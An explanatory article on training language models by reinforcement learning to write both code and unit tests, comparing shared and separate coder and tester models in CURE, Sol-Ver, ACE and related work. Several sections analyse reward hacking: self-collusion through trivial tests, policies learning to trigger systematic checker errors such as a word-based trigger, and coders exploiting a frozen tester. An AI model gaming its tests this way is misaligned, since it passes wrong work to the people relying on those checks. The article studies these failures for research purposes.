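# One model or two for writing code and tests in reinforcement learning

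## What it means for one model or two to write code and tests

Developers train language models to program partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually comes from unit tests. Each unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should return, so a computer can check a program by running it. But good tests are scarce. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five test cases per question. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to write the tests too. Training then involves two roles, a coder that writes solutions and a tester that writes unit tests for them. One model can play both roles, or each role can have its own model.

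### A task, two programs and three tests

Suppose the task is to take a list of at least two integers and return the largest product of any two of them. A correct program compares the product of the two largest numbers with the product of the two smallest, because two negative numbers have a positive product. A wrong program only multiplies the two largest numbers. The two programs agree on every list of positive numbers, so a tester has to find an input on which they differ.

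| Test | Input list | Expected output | Correct program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2, 3, 7 | 14 | returns 21, fails | returns 21, fails |
| Correct but weak | 2, 3, 7 | 21 | returns 21, passes | returns 21, passes |
| Correct and discriminating | −10, −9, 1, 2 | 90 | returns 90, passes | returns 2, fails |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same three kinds of test with their own problem. They also point out that writing a good test can be much easier than solving the problem. Here the tester only has to check a few products by hand, while the coder needs a rule that works for every list.

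### How test results train the coder

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy, a set of weights that turns a prompt into a response. The training program gives the policy a task, samples some responses, runs each one against the tests and turns the results into a reward. The reward may be the share of tests passed, or 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. An update then shifts the weights to make high-reward responses more probable. The program isn't checked against the task description, so an incorrect program that passes the tests is rewarded as if it were correct.

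Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes this comparison within a group. The older method PPO relies on a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

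A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one less likely. Suppose the coder samples four programs for the product task, one correct and three that multiply the two largest numbers. Under the discriminating test the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (Dividing by the sample standard deviation instead would give +1.5 and −0.5; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.) Under the weak test all four programs score 1, so their advantages are zero and the coder learns nothing from the group. The test that expects 14 has the same effect, since all four programs score 0.

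The result is worse when the tester makes the same mistake as the coder. Suppose it writes a test with the input −10, −9, 1, 2 and expects 2. The rewards become 0, 1, 1, 1. The correct program now gets an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones get +0.58 each, so training pushes the coder away from the right answer. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the damage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division enlarges advantages when nearly all answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. With two passes and two failures, the advantages would have been only +1 and −1.

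Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, measure a checker's quality by J, the share of correct programs it passes minus the share of wrong programs it passes. For the four programs above, the discriminating test has J = 1, the weak test and the test that expects 14 both have J = 0, and the test that expects 2 has J = −1. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the average advantage of correct programs minus that of wrong programs equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong programs therefore die out when J is positive, keep the same share when it is zero, and take over when it is negative. As long as J stays positive, the checker's errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the test results while training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks. Accuracy switched from rising to falling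 at J = 0, as predicted. The basic mathematical model assumes that a checker's errors depend only on whether a program is correct, which isn't true when a tester repeatedly misses the same kind of bug.

### The map from roles to models

A role is a job in the workflow, and a model is a set of weights that does the job. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training several language-model roles together, uses a map, φ, to assign roles to models. If one model plays both roles, φ(coder) = φ(tester); otherwise, φ(coder) and φ(tester) are different sets of weights. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent map and explains how it affects training. With a shared model, samples from both roles go into one batch, and one update changes the common weights. With separate models, each model learns only from samples of its own role.

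Five arrangements come up in practice or follow naturally from the map:

- One policy with two prompts. Only the prompt tells the model whether to write a program or a test. CURE, the system of Wang, Yang and colleagues, works this way. Anything the model learns in one role can carry over to the other, for better or worse.
- One frozen base with an adapter per role. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed; the common kind is LoRA. *MapCoder-Lite* (2025) gave four coding roles an adapter each on a frozen model of about 7 billion weights. One adapter has about 20 million weights, against 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning. *MapCoder-Lite* trained its adapters on worked examples, but reinforcement learning can use the same layout. Training in one role then leaves the other role's adapter alone, while both roles still draw on the same frozen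 knowledge.
- Two fully trained models from one checkpoint. The coder and the tester start as identical copies and diverge as they train on different outputs and rewards. Code-A1 is an example.
- Two models of different families. Here the roles also differ in what they read in pre-training. *UnityMAS-O* lets each role have a model of a different size with its own optimizer, so software need not stand in the way. The difficulty lies in reading the result, because models from different families usually differ in skill as well as in the mistakes they make.
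- A trained tester that is then frozen. After training CURE, Wang and colleagues used the finished model to write the tests that rewarded a fresh base model. A frozen tester gives the coder a stable target. It also cannot adapt when the coder starts making new kinds of mistakes, and any hole in its tests stays open.

### Four choices that come bundled together

The map specifies which weights play which role. Researchers must also decide whether the two roles' rewards agree or oppose each other, whether the tester sees the candidate code, and whether to check the result with trusted material from the dataset. Researchers who move from one model to two often change some of these choices as well.

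Rewards agree when the two roles gain together. In the coder and tester workflow of Zhao and colleagues, both roles receive a team reward for the program's pass rate on trusted tests, and the tester earns more when a trusted program passes the tester's tests. In Code-A1 the rewards oppose each other, because the coder earns more when its code passes the generated tests and the tester earns more when the code fails them. Opposed rewards need a check on the tests. Every program, right or wrong, fails the test that expects 14, so without a check the tester would earn full reward for writing it.

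A white-box tester reads the candidate program. It could notice that the wrong program doesn't handle negative numbers and write a test for that. A black-box tester reads only the task description and has to anticipate which mistakes a coder is likely to make. Its tests are less targeted, but the same tests can be run on every candidate. If a white-box tester writes new tests for each candidate, the programs in a GRPO group may be scored on different tests.

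The trusted material is mainly either a reference solution or a set of ground-truth tests, both of which come with the dataset. A reference solution is a program that the dataset supplies as correct, so running it on a test's input shows what the output should be. This exposes the tests that expect 14 and 2, but not the weak test, whose expected output is right. Ground-truth tests sort the candidate programs into right and wrong. The training program can then check which generated tests pass the right programs and fail the wrong ones, though the sorting is only as good as the ground-truth tests' coverage. A system with neither has to rely on agreement between programs and generated tests, which can agree even when both are wrong.

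A comparison of one model with two isolates the effect of sharing a model only if rewards, what each role can see, and outside checks stay fixed. In the Code-A1 experiments, the tester sees the candidate code in the main two-model system but not in the single-model baseline, so a difference in scores could come from either sharing the model or hiding the code. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, come closer to isolating the effect of sharing. They train each workflow once with one adapter for all roles and once with an adapter per role type, keeping the reward and its normalization identical, though their roles include generators and evaluators rather than unit testers. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) similarly compares shared and dedicated adapters for a searcher and a generator.

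Even in a clean experiment, replacing one shared policy with two separate ones changes more than whether the roles share weights. Separate policies have more trainable weights in total, and each sees fewer samples. Zeng and colleagues note that, in their setup, the choice also affects how many optimizer steps each role gets and whether the roles share the optimizer's running statistics. These side effects follow from the choice itself, but an experimenter who knows about them can adjust for some of them.

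### Self-collusion and shared blind spots

Researchers give two different reasons to worry about one model testing its own code. One is self-collusion, which comes from incentives. Wang and colleagues argue in the Code-A1 paper that a single model that can see the candidate code learns to write trivial tests, because the reward it gains as coder offsets the reward it loses as tester. On the product task, it would test only lists of small positive numbers and earn the coder's reward for the wrong program.

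How strong this incentive is depends on how rewards are assigned. GRPO credits each response with its own reward, so the coder's success directly reinforces an easy test only if the tester's reward includes that success. Two separate models would have the same incentive to write easy tests if both were rewarded whenever a program passed the generated tests. But a shared policy whose code is scored only on ground-truth tests gets no higher coding reward from writing easy tests. Splitting the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the incentive, which depends at least as much on the rewards.

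Easy tests also have other causes. The CURE paper warns that a tester will drift towards trivial tests if its reward depends only on whether correct programs pass. The test with input 2, 3, 7 and output 21 would earn full reward under that rule. A tester can learn to write such tests even if its reward doesn't depend on the coder's score, so a run that ends in trivial tests is not by itself evidence of collusion.

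The coder and tester can share a blind spot without any incentive to do so, even when both are trying to do their jobs well. For example, both may overlook the fact that two negative numbers have a positive product. If the tester never tries a list with two negative numbers, the wrong program passes every test. If it tries one but expects 2, the wrong program passes that test and the correct one fails. A reference solution would correct the expected output, but it cannot supply an input that the tester never thought of. Two models trained from one checkpoint start with the same oversights, so giving each role its own weights does not guarantee that their oversights will differ.

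Blind spots matter more to training than a tester's average error rate suggests, because they recur. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while randomly inverting all the test results for some groups of programs. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of that of the error-free runs, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. But Plesner and colleagues chose the errors anew each time a task came up, so a task that gave a misleading signal once would usually give a correct one the next time. A tester that always forgets negative numbers gives the wrong signal on the product task every time, and they say their experiments do not model such persistent blind spots.

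*Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the same distinction between random errors and systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by rewarding wrong responses that matched a fixed pattern. Some patterns left the model stuck at a lower level of performance, and one, triggered by the word "python", made training collapse. When that trigger worked only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and training was only slightly delayed. These errors were artificial, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies persistent false positives that were already present in a deployed test suite.

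## CURE: one model rewarded in both roles

CURE trains one language model to write both programs and unit tests. It is a simple example of a shared policy with a separate reward for each role. Wang and colleagues released it in June 2025, revised the paper that September and presented it at NeurIPS 2025. They named the trained models ReasonFlux-Coder. Researchers who later trained two models, including the Code-A1 group, compared their results with CURE's.

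### One training step

CURE needs programming tasks that come with ground-truth tests. For each task, a training step goes as follows:

1. The policy reads the task and writes *n* programs.
2. The same policy, given a different prompt, writes *m* tests for the task.
3. The training program runs every program on every generated test and every ground-truth test. It records the results in an execution matrix, with a row for each program, a column for each test, and a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure.
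4. Each program earns a reward from its results on the ground-truth tests. Each generated test earns a reward from its column of the matrix.
5. The training program updates the weights using the programs and their rewards, then updates the same weights using the tests and their rewards.

In the main experiments *n* and *m* are both 16, so the generated tests alone require 256 runs per task.

The tester is black-box. Its prompt calls for one input, the expected output and an explanation, and describes a good test as one that is accurate and can distinguish correct code from incorrect code. The prompt also instructs the model to start with an input it can handle reliably, work out the output step by step, and choose another input if it is unsure. This is sensible advice for a tester that has to compute the answer by hand, but it also steers the model towards easy inputs, so the reward has to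 encourage the model to look for inputs that expose mistakes.

A test can catch a wrong program even when its input is easy to solve. One task in the CURE paper is to split a list into three consecutive parts so that the sum of the parts' first elements is as small as possible. The task description gives the list 1, 2, 3, 12, for which the answer is 6. A wrong program that adds the first three numbers also returns 6. ReasonFlux-Coder-14B proposed the list 2, 3, 4, 1, tried the three possible splits and correctly concluded that the answer is again 6. The wrong program returns 9 and fails this test.

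### When more tests help

Wang and colleagues derive the tester's reward from a selection problem. Suppose there is one correct program and one wrong program, and the one that passes more generated tests wins. This is the simplest case of Best-of-N, which means sampling N programs and keeping the one that passes the most generated tests. Three probabilities determine whether the correct program tends to win:

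- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct, meaning that its expected output is right.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

The derivation assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. This holds only for tasks where each input has exactly one acceptable output.

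On any one test, the correct program pulls ahead if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). The wrong program pulls ahead if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise the two programs tie. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Suppose that in the product task, where the wrong program multiplies the two largest numbers, the tester writes three tests equally often: 2, 3, 7 with the wrong answer 14; 2, 3, 7 with the right answer 21; and −10, −9, 1, 2 with the right answer 90. Two of the three tests are correct, so p_u = 2/3. The wrong program passes one of those two, so p_01 = 1/2. It fails the test that expects 14, so p_00 = 0 and μ = 1/3. If the tester also writes, just as often, a test with the input −10, −9, 1, 2 that expects 2, all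 three probabilities become 1/2. μ then falls to 0, because only the wrong program passes the new test, which appears as often as the test that expects 90, which only the correct program passes.

By the CURE theorem, as the number of tests grows, the probability that the correct program scores higher approaches 1 if μ is positive and 0 if μ is negative. Extra tests therefore make the selection worse when μ is negative. For a positive μ, Wang and colleagues also prove that the probability with *m* tests is at least 1 − exp(−μ²m/8). This bound is loose. With p_u = 0.7, p_01 = 0.4 and p_00 = 0.1, μ is 0.39, and the formula guarantees only a 26% chance of choosing correctly with 16 tests. The exact probability under the same assumptions is more than 99%.

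μ is closely related to J, the measure of a checker's quality that Rad and colleagues use in their model of GRPO. A correct program passes a random generated test with probability p_u. A wrong program passes it with probability p_u p_01 + (1 − p_u)p_00. Subtracting the second from the first gives μ, so μ is the value of J for a single randomly drawn test. A tester whose tests help to select programs should therefore also be useful for rewarding them, and Wang and colleagues later tried this.

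The proof assumes that the tests are independent draws with the same probabilities of success and failure. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt does give independent draws, but the probabilities depend on the task and on the wrong program's particular bug. The average μ over a benchmark can be positive while μ for one bug is zero or negative, for instance when coder and tester misread a task in the same way. Drawing more tests from the same tester then doesn't help with that bug.

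### From μ to a reward for each test

The training program cannot observe these probabilities, but it can estimate them from the execution matrix. It first labels a program correct if the program passes all the ground-truth tests, and wrong otherwise. For each generated test it then sets p_u to 1 if every correct program passes the test and to 0 if any of them fails. It estimates p_01 and p_00 by the share of wrong programs that pass. Putting these estimates into the formula for μ and multiplying by the number of wrong programs, which is the same for every test of the task, gives a simple rule:

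- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose the coder has written two correct programs for the product task and two wrong ones that multiply the two largest numbers. The four tests then earn these rewards:

| Test | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Reward | Reward from the formula as printed |
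|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10, −9, 1, 2 → 90 | both pass | both fail | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 7 → 21 | both pass | both pass | 0 | −2 |
| 2, 3, 7 → 14 | both fail | both fail | 0 | 0 |
| −10, −9, 1, 2 → 2 | both fail | both pass | −2 | −2 |

The table includes the last column because the equation in the CURE paper seems to contain an error. It estimates p_u by multiplying, over all *n* programs, the program's label by its result on the test. A wrong program has the label 0, so one wrong program makes the whole product 0. Taken literally, the equation never gives a positive reward, and the nonsensical test that expects 14 ties with the best test in the table. But Wang and colleagues describe the estimate in words as 1 if all correct programs pass and 0 otherwise, so the product should run over the correct programs only. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several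 authors with CURE, describes the reward in words that match the rule above.

The rule only gives the tester a useful reward when the coder's programs for a task include both correct and incorrect ones. If all 16 programs are correct, every test scores 0 and the tester learns nothing from the task. If none is correct, every test meets the condition that all correct programs pass, because there are no correct programs to fail it. The test that expects 14 would then earn the maximum reward, because every program fails it. An implementation therefore has to skip such tasks or treat them separately.

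### Why easy tests earn nothing

CURE gives the model no incentive for self-collusion, because the coder's reward comes only from ground-truth tests. The tester also gets no reward for easy tests, since a test that every program passes scores 0.

The tester's reward still depends on the coder, because the tester can earn more when the coder writes more wrong programs for it to catch. A model in both roles could in principle raise its test rewards by coding badly. But the update on the programs uses only their own rewards, which fall when the programs fail ground-truth tests, so it does not reinforce bad code for the tester's benefit.

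Wang and colleagues say that CURE needs no ground-truth code (reference solutions), which earlier methods for fine-tuning test writers relied on heavily. In place of a reference solution, CURE uses the policy's own programs that pass all the ground-truth tests. It also runs the tester's tests against mistakes that the coder currently makes, which a reference solution could not provide. But every reward still depends on trusted tests from the dataset. The coder's reward comes directly from those tests, and the tester's reward comes from programs sorted using them.

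Gaps in the ground-truth tests can therefore mislead the tester. Suppose the ground-truth tests for the product task contain only positive numbers, and the coder has written two programs. One multiplies the two largest numbers, passes all the ground-truth tests and gets the label "correct". The other multiplies the first two numbers in the list and fails. The test with the input −10, −9, 1, 2 and the right answer 90 earns −1, because the program labeled "correct" fails it and the other program happens to pass it. The weaker test with the input 2, 3, 7 and the answer 21 earns +1, because the program labeled "correct" passes it and the other program fails it. Training then moves the tester away from the negative numbers that would have revealed the gap.

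### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which have about 7 and 14 billion weights. They trained each for 350 steps on about 4,500 of the easier problems in CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition tasks. On five benchmarks, they measured how often a generated test was correct, how often a single program was correct, and how often Best-of-N chose a correct program from 16 candidates using 16 generated tests. The table gives the percentages before and after training.

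| Benchmark | Tests, 7B | Programs, 7B | Best-of-N, 7B | Tests, 14B | Programs, 14B | Best-of-N, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 26.5 → 54.8 | 31.1 → 37.1 | 35.9 → 51.6 | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 |
| MBPP | 35.8 → 79.4 | 66.3 → 70.2 | 79.4 → 84.6 | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 → 57.7 | 26.9 → 31.2 | 32.6 → 42.7 | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
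| CodeContests | 26.7 → 62.6 | 21.2 → 25.9 | 25.8 → 34.1 | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 |
| CodeForces | 18.9 → 45.6 | 5.4 → 8.2 | 8.9 → 16.1 | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |

Averaged over both models and all five benchmarks, test accuracy rose by 37.8 percentage points, program accuracy by 5.3 and Best-of-N accuracy by 9.0. Both roles improved on every benchmark at both model sizes. The gains in program accuracy are large compared with their standard errors, which are at most about 0.4 points, but these errors come from repeating the evaluation 16 times and don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The Best-of-N figures come from a single evaluation run per benchmark.

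The tests improved far more than the programs. On CodeForces, the 14B model writes correct tests 82.3% of the time but solves only 12.1% of the problems. This is possible because a correct test can be much easier to write than a solution.

Test accuracy only measures whether the expected output is right. Wang and colleagues checked this against reference solutions where the benchmark had them. For the other benchmarks, they used programs that passed all the ground-truth tests, written by another model, QwQ-32B, in at most three attempts. Problems that QwQ-32B could not solve have no such program, so the accuracy on CodeForces may over-represent easier problems. A correct but weak test also counts as a success. In *RLAnything*, Wang and colleagues separately measure how accurately the generated tests identify whether a program is correct. On LiveBench, 73.3% of a 14B tester's tests were correct,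 but it scored only 37.9% on this measure.

The CURE experiments also included Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. After 50 steps of training, its test accuracy on LiveBench rose from 36.8% to 84.6%, but its program accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 74.6%. In one example, the trained model designs a test about choosing university courses and gives 10 as the expected answer. It then finds that another pair of courses gives 11 and changes the timetable so that those two courses clash. Such checking uses many tokens, and before training the model used an average of 4,711 for a LiveBench test. Wang and colleagues adjusted the test reward to favour shorter responses, which cut the average length across benchmarks to 64.8% of the original.

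### Using the trained tester with other coders

A gain in Best-of-N can come from better programs, better tests or both. To isolate the effect of the tests, Wang and colleagues kept the coder fixed and changed the tester. They sampled 16 programs from GPT-4o-mini and selected among them using either GPT-4o-mini's own tests or tests from ReasonFlux-Coder-4B. Accuracy was on average 5.5 points higher with the ReasonFlux tests. The gain was 1.8 points when GPT-4.1-mini was the coder.

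ReasonFlux-Coder-4B also beat the untrained Qwen3-4B as a tester, so at least part of its value comes from training. But the GPT results don't show whether a different model catches mistakes that a model's own tests miss, because ReasonFlux-Coder-4B differs from GPT-4o-mini both in origin and in its training as a tester. Separating these two effects would require a tester from another family that is no more accurate than GPT-4o-mini.

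Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps with rewards from tests that ReasonFlux-Coder-4B wrote, and repeated the training with the dataset's labelled tests. Program accuracy, test accuracy and Best-of-N improved by comparable amounts in the two runs. This fits the prediction that a tester with positive μ can guide both selection and training.

Wang and colleagues call this label-free reinforcement learning, but it still depends on labels from an earlier stage, because ReasonFlux-Coder-4B learned from ground-truth tests. The practical benefit is that a developer could train a tester on tasks that have trusted tests and then use it on tasks that have none. The run was less than half as long as the main CURE training, so the coder had less time to exploit weaknesses in the frozen tester's tests.

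### What the ablations compare

Wang and colleagues ran several ablations of CURE, each removing or replacing one part of the method to see how much it contributed. For each, they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps and tested the resulting model on LiveBench. They report that full CURE outperformed every altered version.

One alternative replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the responses that had earned positive rewards, which discards the information in the bad responses. Another gave a test a reward of 1 if all correct programs passed it and 0 otherwise. The full reward made the tests more discriminating than this 0-or-1 reward did, but wrong programs still passed 36.5% of correct tests, compared with 42.2% under the 0-or-1 reward. They passed 9.1% of wrong tests, compared with 14.7%.

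In the ablation most relevant to choosing between one model and two, the model was trained only as a coder. Its tests did not become more accurate, so it gained less from Best-of-N. Learning to write better programs evidently did not teach the model to write better tests, even though both roles used the same weights.

The coder-only run is also half of a two-model version of CURE. Because the coder's reward does not depend on the generated tests, a coder with its own weights would train on the same programs and rewards as in that run. If the second role had badly disrupted the coder, the shared model should have written worse programs than the coder-only model. Wang and colleagues report no such loss. But their explanation of CURE's advantage over coder-only training is about tests and Best-of-N, not single programs, and a small effect in either direction might not show up in 100 steps on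 one benchmark.

No run in CURE trains a tester alone or pairs a separately trained coder with a separately trained tester. CURE therefore shows that one policy can improve at both roles, but leaves open whether one policy does better than two. A fairly simple experiment could test this by starting with two copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and updating one only on programs and the other only on tests, with the same rewards and number of samples as CURE.

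In *RLAnything*, Wang and colleagues do use two models for coding, a 7B coder and a 14B tester, with the same reward for each test. The untrained coder's scores are within 0.2 points of those in the CURE paper on the three benchmarks that both use, so the coders' scores after training can be set side by side:

| Training of the 7B coder | LiveBench | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
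| CURE, same model as tester | 37.1 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| RLAnything, separate 14B tester, not trained | 38.8 | 31.4 | 25.8 |
| RLAnything, separate 14B tester, trained | 40.0 | 31.7 | 26.5 |
| RLAnything, trained tester and adapted tasks | 43.2 | 34.1 | 27.3 |

Scores are slightly higher with the separate tester in most cases, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. The tester is twice the size of the coder, and each task gets 32 programs and 32 tests instead of 16 of each. RLAnything's general method also adds the reward model's judgments to the policy's reward, and in coding the tester serves as the reward model, whereas in CURE the generated tests don't affect the coder's reward. The trained tester's test accuracies on the three benchmarks (73.3%, 81.4% and 86.0%) are identical to those of ReasonFlux-Coder-14B in the CURE paper, so the tester, or at least its scores,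 may have come from the earlier shared-policy training.

The largest gains in the table come from adapting the tasks. When the coder solves a task more than 80% or less than 20% of the time, a language model rewrites it to be harder or easier. Wang and colleagues argue that very easy and very hard tasks give the reward model an unbalanced mix of good and bad work. CURE's test reward has a similar problem, because it needs both correct and wrong programs to compare. A comparison of one model with two therefore also needs to hold task difficulty fixed, since a better coder changes which tasks its tester can learn from.

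## Sol-Ver, ACE and COSPLAY: one model checked mainly by its own tests

CURE needs trusted tests to sort programs into right and wrong, but many programming tasks don't have them. Three later or parallel systems rely more on the model's own output. Sol-Ver trains a model on programs and tests that agree with each other, and uses no trusted tests in training. ACE's tester looks only for inputs that crash programs, so it needs no expected outputs, although ACE still uses trusted tests to choose programs. CoSPlay generates programs and tests for the task at hand and uses the agreement among them to pick a program, without training the model.

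None of the three uses GRPO. Sol-Ver and ACE select some of the model's responses and fine-tune on them, so the selection rule serves the same purpose as the reward in CURE.

A simple misreading shows which errors each rule allows. Suppose a task says to remove duplicates from a list of integers, and its author wants the remaining numbers in their original order. The model assumes that order doesn't matter and writes a program that returns the numbers sorted. For the input 3, 1, 3, 2, the right answer is 3, 1, 2. The program returns 1, 2, 3, and the model's test expects the same output, so the wrong program passes.

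### Sol-Ver: training on pairs that agree

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B for three rounds. The model wrote its own tasks, using snippets of open-source code as inspiration, which gave 103,280 distinct tasks. A round then goes as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for each task.
2. The model writes test inputs, including corner cases. It works out the expected output for each input several times, and the most common answer becomes the expected output.
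3. The training program keeps a set of tests that exercises as many branches of the code as possible and has varied expected outputs. (If every test expected "True", a program that always returned "True" would pass.)
4. The training program runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test, Sol-Ver treats that program and the tests as correct.
5. The model trains on these programs and tests, first by ordinary fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

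The coder's rejected responses are the programs that failed the tests, and the tester's are the answers that lost the vote in step 2.

The sorting program meets this standard. It passes the model's tests, so it becomes an example of good code. A sampled program that keeps the original order returns 3, 1, 2, fails the tests, and becomes a rejected example. If 3, 1, 2 came up in the vote, it also becomes a rejected expected output. Training then pushes both roles away from the correct reading.

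The result would be the opposite if most sampled answers kept the original order. Sol-Ver can therefore correct a misreading that the model makes occasionally, but it reinforces one that the model makes most of the time. Lin and colleagues describe one correction, on a task that asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers in a labelled format. The first-round tests expected a bare number, while the third-round tests included the label.

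Agreement is still a useful filter. In the first round, only 45% of the examples had a program that passed all the tests. Lin and colleagues tried a looser rule that also accepted programs with any pass rate above zero, which raised the number of preference pairs from 12,525 to 25,525. The model solved 38.6% of MBPP problems before training, 40.8% after training with the strict rule that programs pass every test, and 36.0% after training with the looser rule.

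The table gives percentages before training and after three rounds.

| Measure | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 38.6 → 41.0 | 18.2 → 27.2 |
| Expected outputs that are correct | 42.7 → 51.8 | 20.1 → 41.5 |
| Wrong programs that pass the generated tests | 12.8 → 9.6 | 20.8 → 18.6 |

These independent benchmarks have their own trusted tests, so the gains reflect more than the model agreeing with itself more often. Most of the coding gain came in the first round, after which the model solved 26.0% of LiveCodeBench. The 17.49% relative improvement in test generation reported in the abstract is the average fall in the last row of the table, not a rise in accuracy.

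The last row is also the closest the Sol-Ver experiments come to measuring shared blind spots, because the wrong programs came from the same Llama model before training. On LiveCodeBench, the tester became twice as accurate at predicting outputs, but the share of wrong programs that passed its tests fell by only about two percentage points. Accuracy was measured on supplied inputs, so the tester may still be poor at finding inputs that expose a bug. It may also still misread some tasks in the same way the coder did. Lin and colleagues don't break down the false acceptances by cause.

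Sol-Ver does not try a separately trained tester either. Its closest comparison is between the testers from its first two rounds, which agreed about 75% of the time on MBPP and 72% on LiveCodeBench. Combining the two testers gave a test accuracy of 51.12% on MBPP, against 51.01% for the second-round tester alone, and the gain on LiveCodeBench was even smaller. Sol-Ver uses this combination to filter the data for the third round. In the duplicates example, combining the testers would help only if one of them had stopped misreading the task.

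### ACE: looking for crashes

A tester that must supply expected outputs can only use inputs whose answers it can work out. *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) argues that a moderately good coder soon passes most of these tests, so they stop separating good programs from bad ones. In ACE the tester writes only an input, and a program fails if it raises an error or exceeds the time or memory limit.

A crash shows that a program is wrong even when the expected output is unknown, because a correct program should finish normally on every valid input. Suppose the list in the duplicates task may be empty. A program that reads the first number without checking that there is one will crash on the empty list.

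But a program that finishes and returns a wrong answer counts as a success. The crash signal therefore doesn't catch misread tasks, wrong formulas or any other mistake that produces an ordinary-looking output. It would miss the sorting program and the product-task program that only multiplies the two largest numbers. The signal can also count a correct program as a failure, because a slow calculation can exceed the time limit just as an endless loop does.

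For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 inputs. An input is a good example for the tester if it makes some programs fail and lets others finish, and a bad example if every program finishes. ACE then trains the tester with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which is similar to DPO but uses single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs.

ACE discards an input if every program fails on it, since such inputs are often invalid. This rule also discards valid inputs that expose a bug shared by every program. If all 16 programs fail on an empty list, for example, that input never reaches the training data.

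The rule for choosing programs depends much more on ground-truth tests. The ACE paper's abstract says that supervision comes solely from execution outcomes, but these include results on ground-truth tests with expected outputs. To qualify for training, a program must pass at least 80% of the ground-truth tests and finish normally on at least 30% of the generated inputs. ACE then ranks the qualifying programs by a score that weights the ground-truth pass rate at 0.6 and the share of crash-free runs at 0.4, and keeps at most two of the 16.

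This ranking can favour a wrong program. A program that fails a fifth of the ground-truth tests but never crashes scores 0.88, while one that passes every ground-truth test but crashes on half of the generated inputs scores 0.8.

In the duplicates example, ACE never learns the wrong expected output, because its tests have no expected outputs. The input 3, 1, 3, 2 would count as a bad example for the tester if no program crashed on it. ACE rejects the sorting program if order matters in more than a fifth of the ground-truth tests. If most of the lists in those tests are already sorted, the program can qualify, and not crashing on the generated inputs helps its ranking.

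Huang and colleagues trained two models for five rounds on about 4,500 CodeContests problems. The share of programs that were correct rose on all three benchmarks:

| Model | CodeContests | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 41.7 → 46.7 | 25.6 → 35.8 | 32.4 → 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.2 → 29.3 | 24.1 → 28.8 | 30.4 → 38.9 |

The CodeContests problems were held out from training, and MBPP and LiveCodeBench are separate datasets. The 7B model also beat the 7B model trained with CURE on CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, but scored lower on MBPP (28.8% against 29.5%). The gains don't show how much the crash signal contributed, because Huang and colleagues report no run that selects programs with the ground-truth tests alone.

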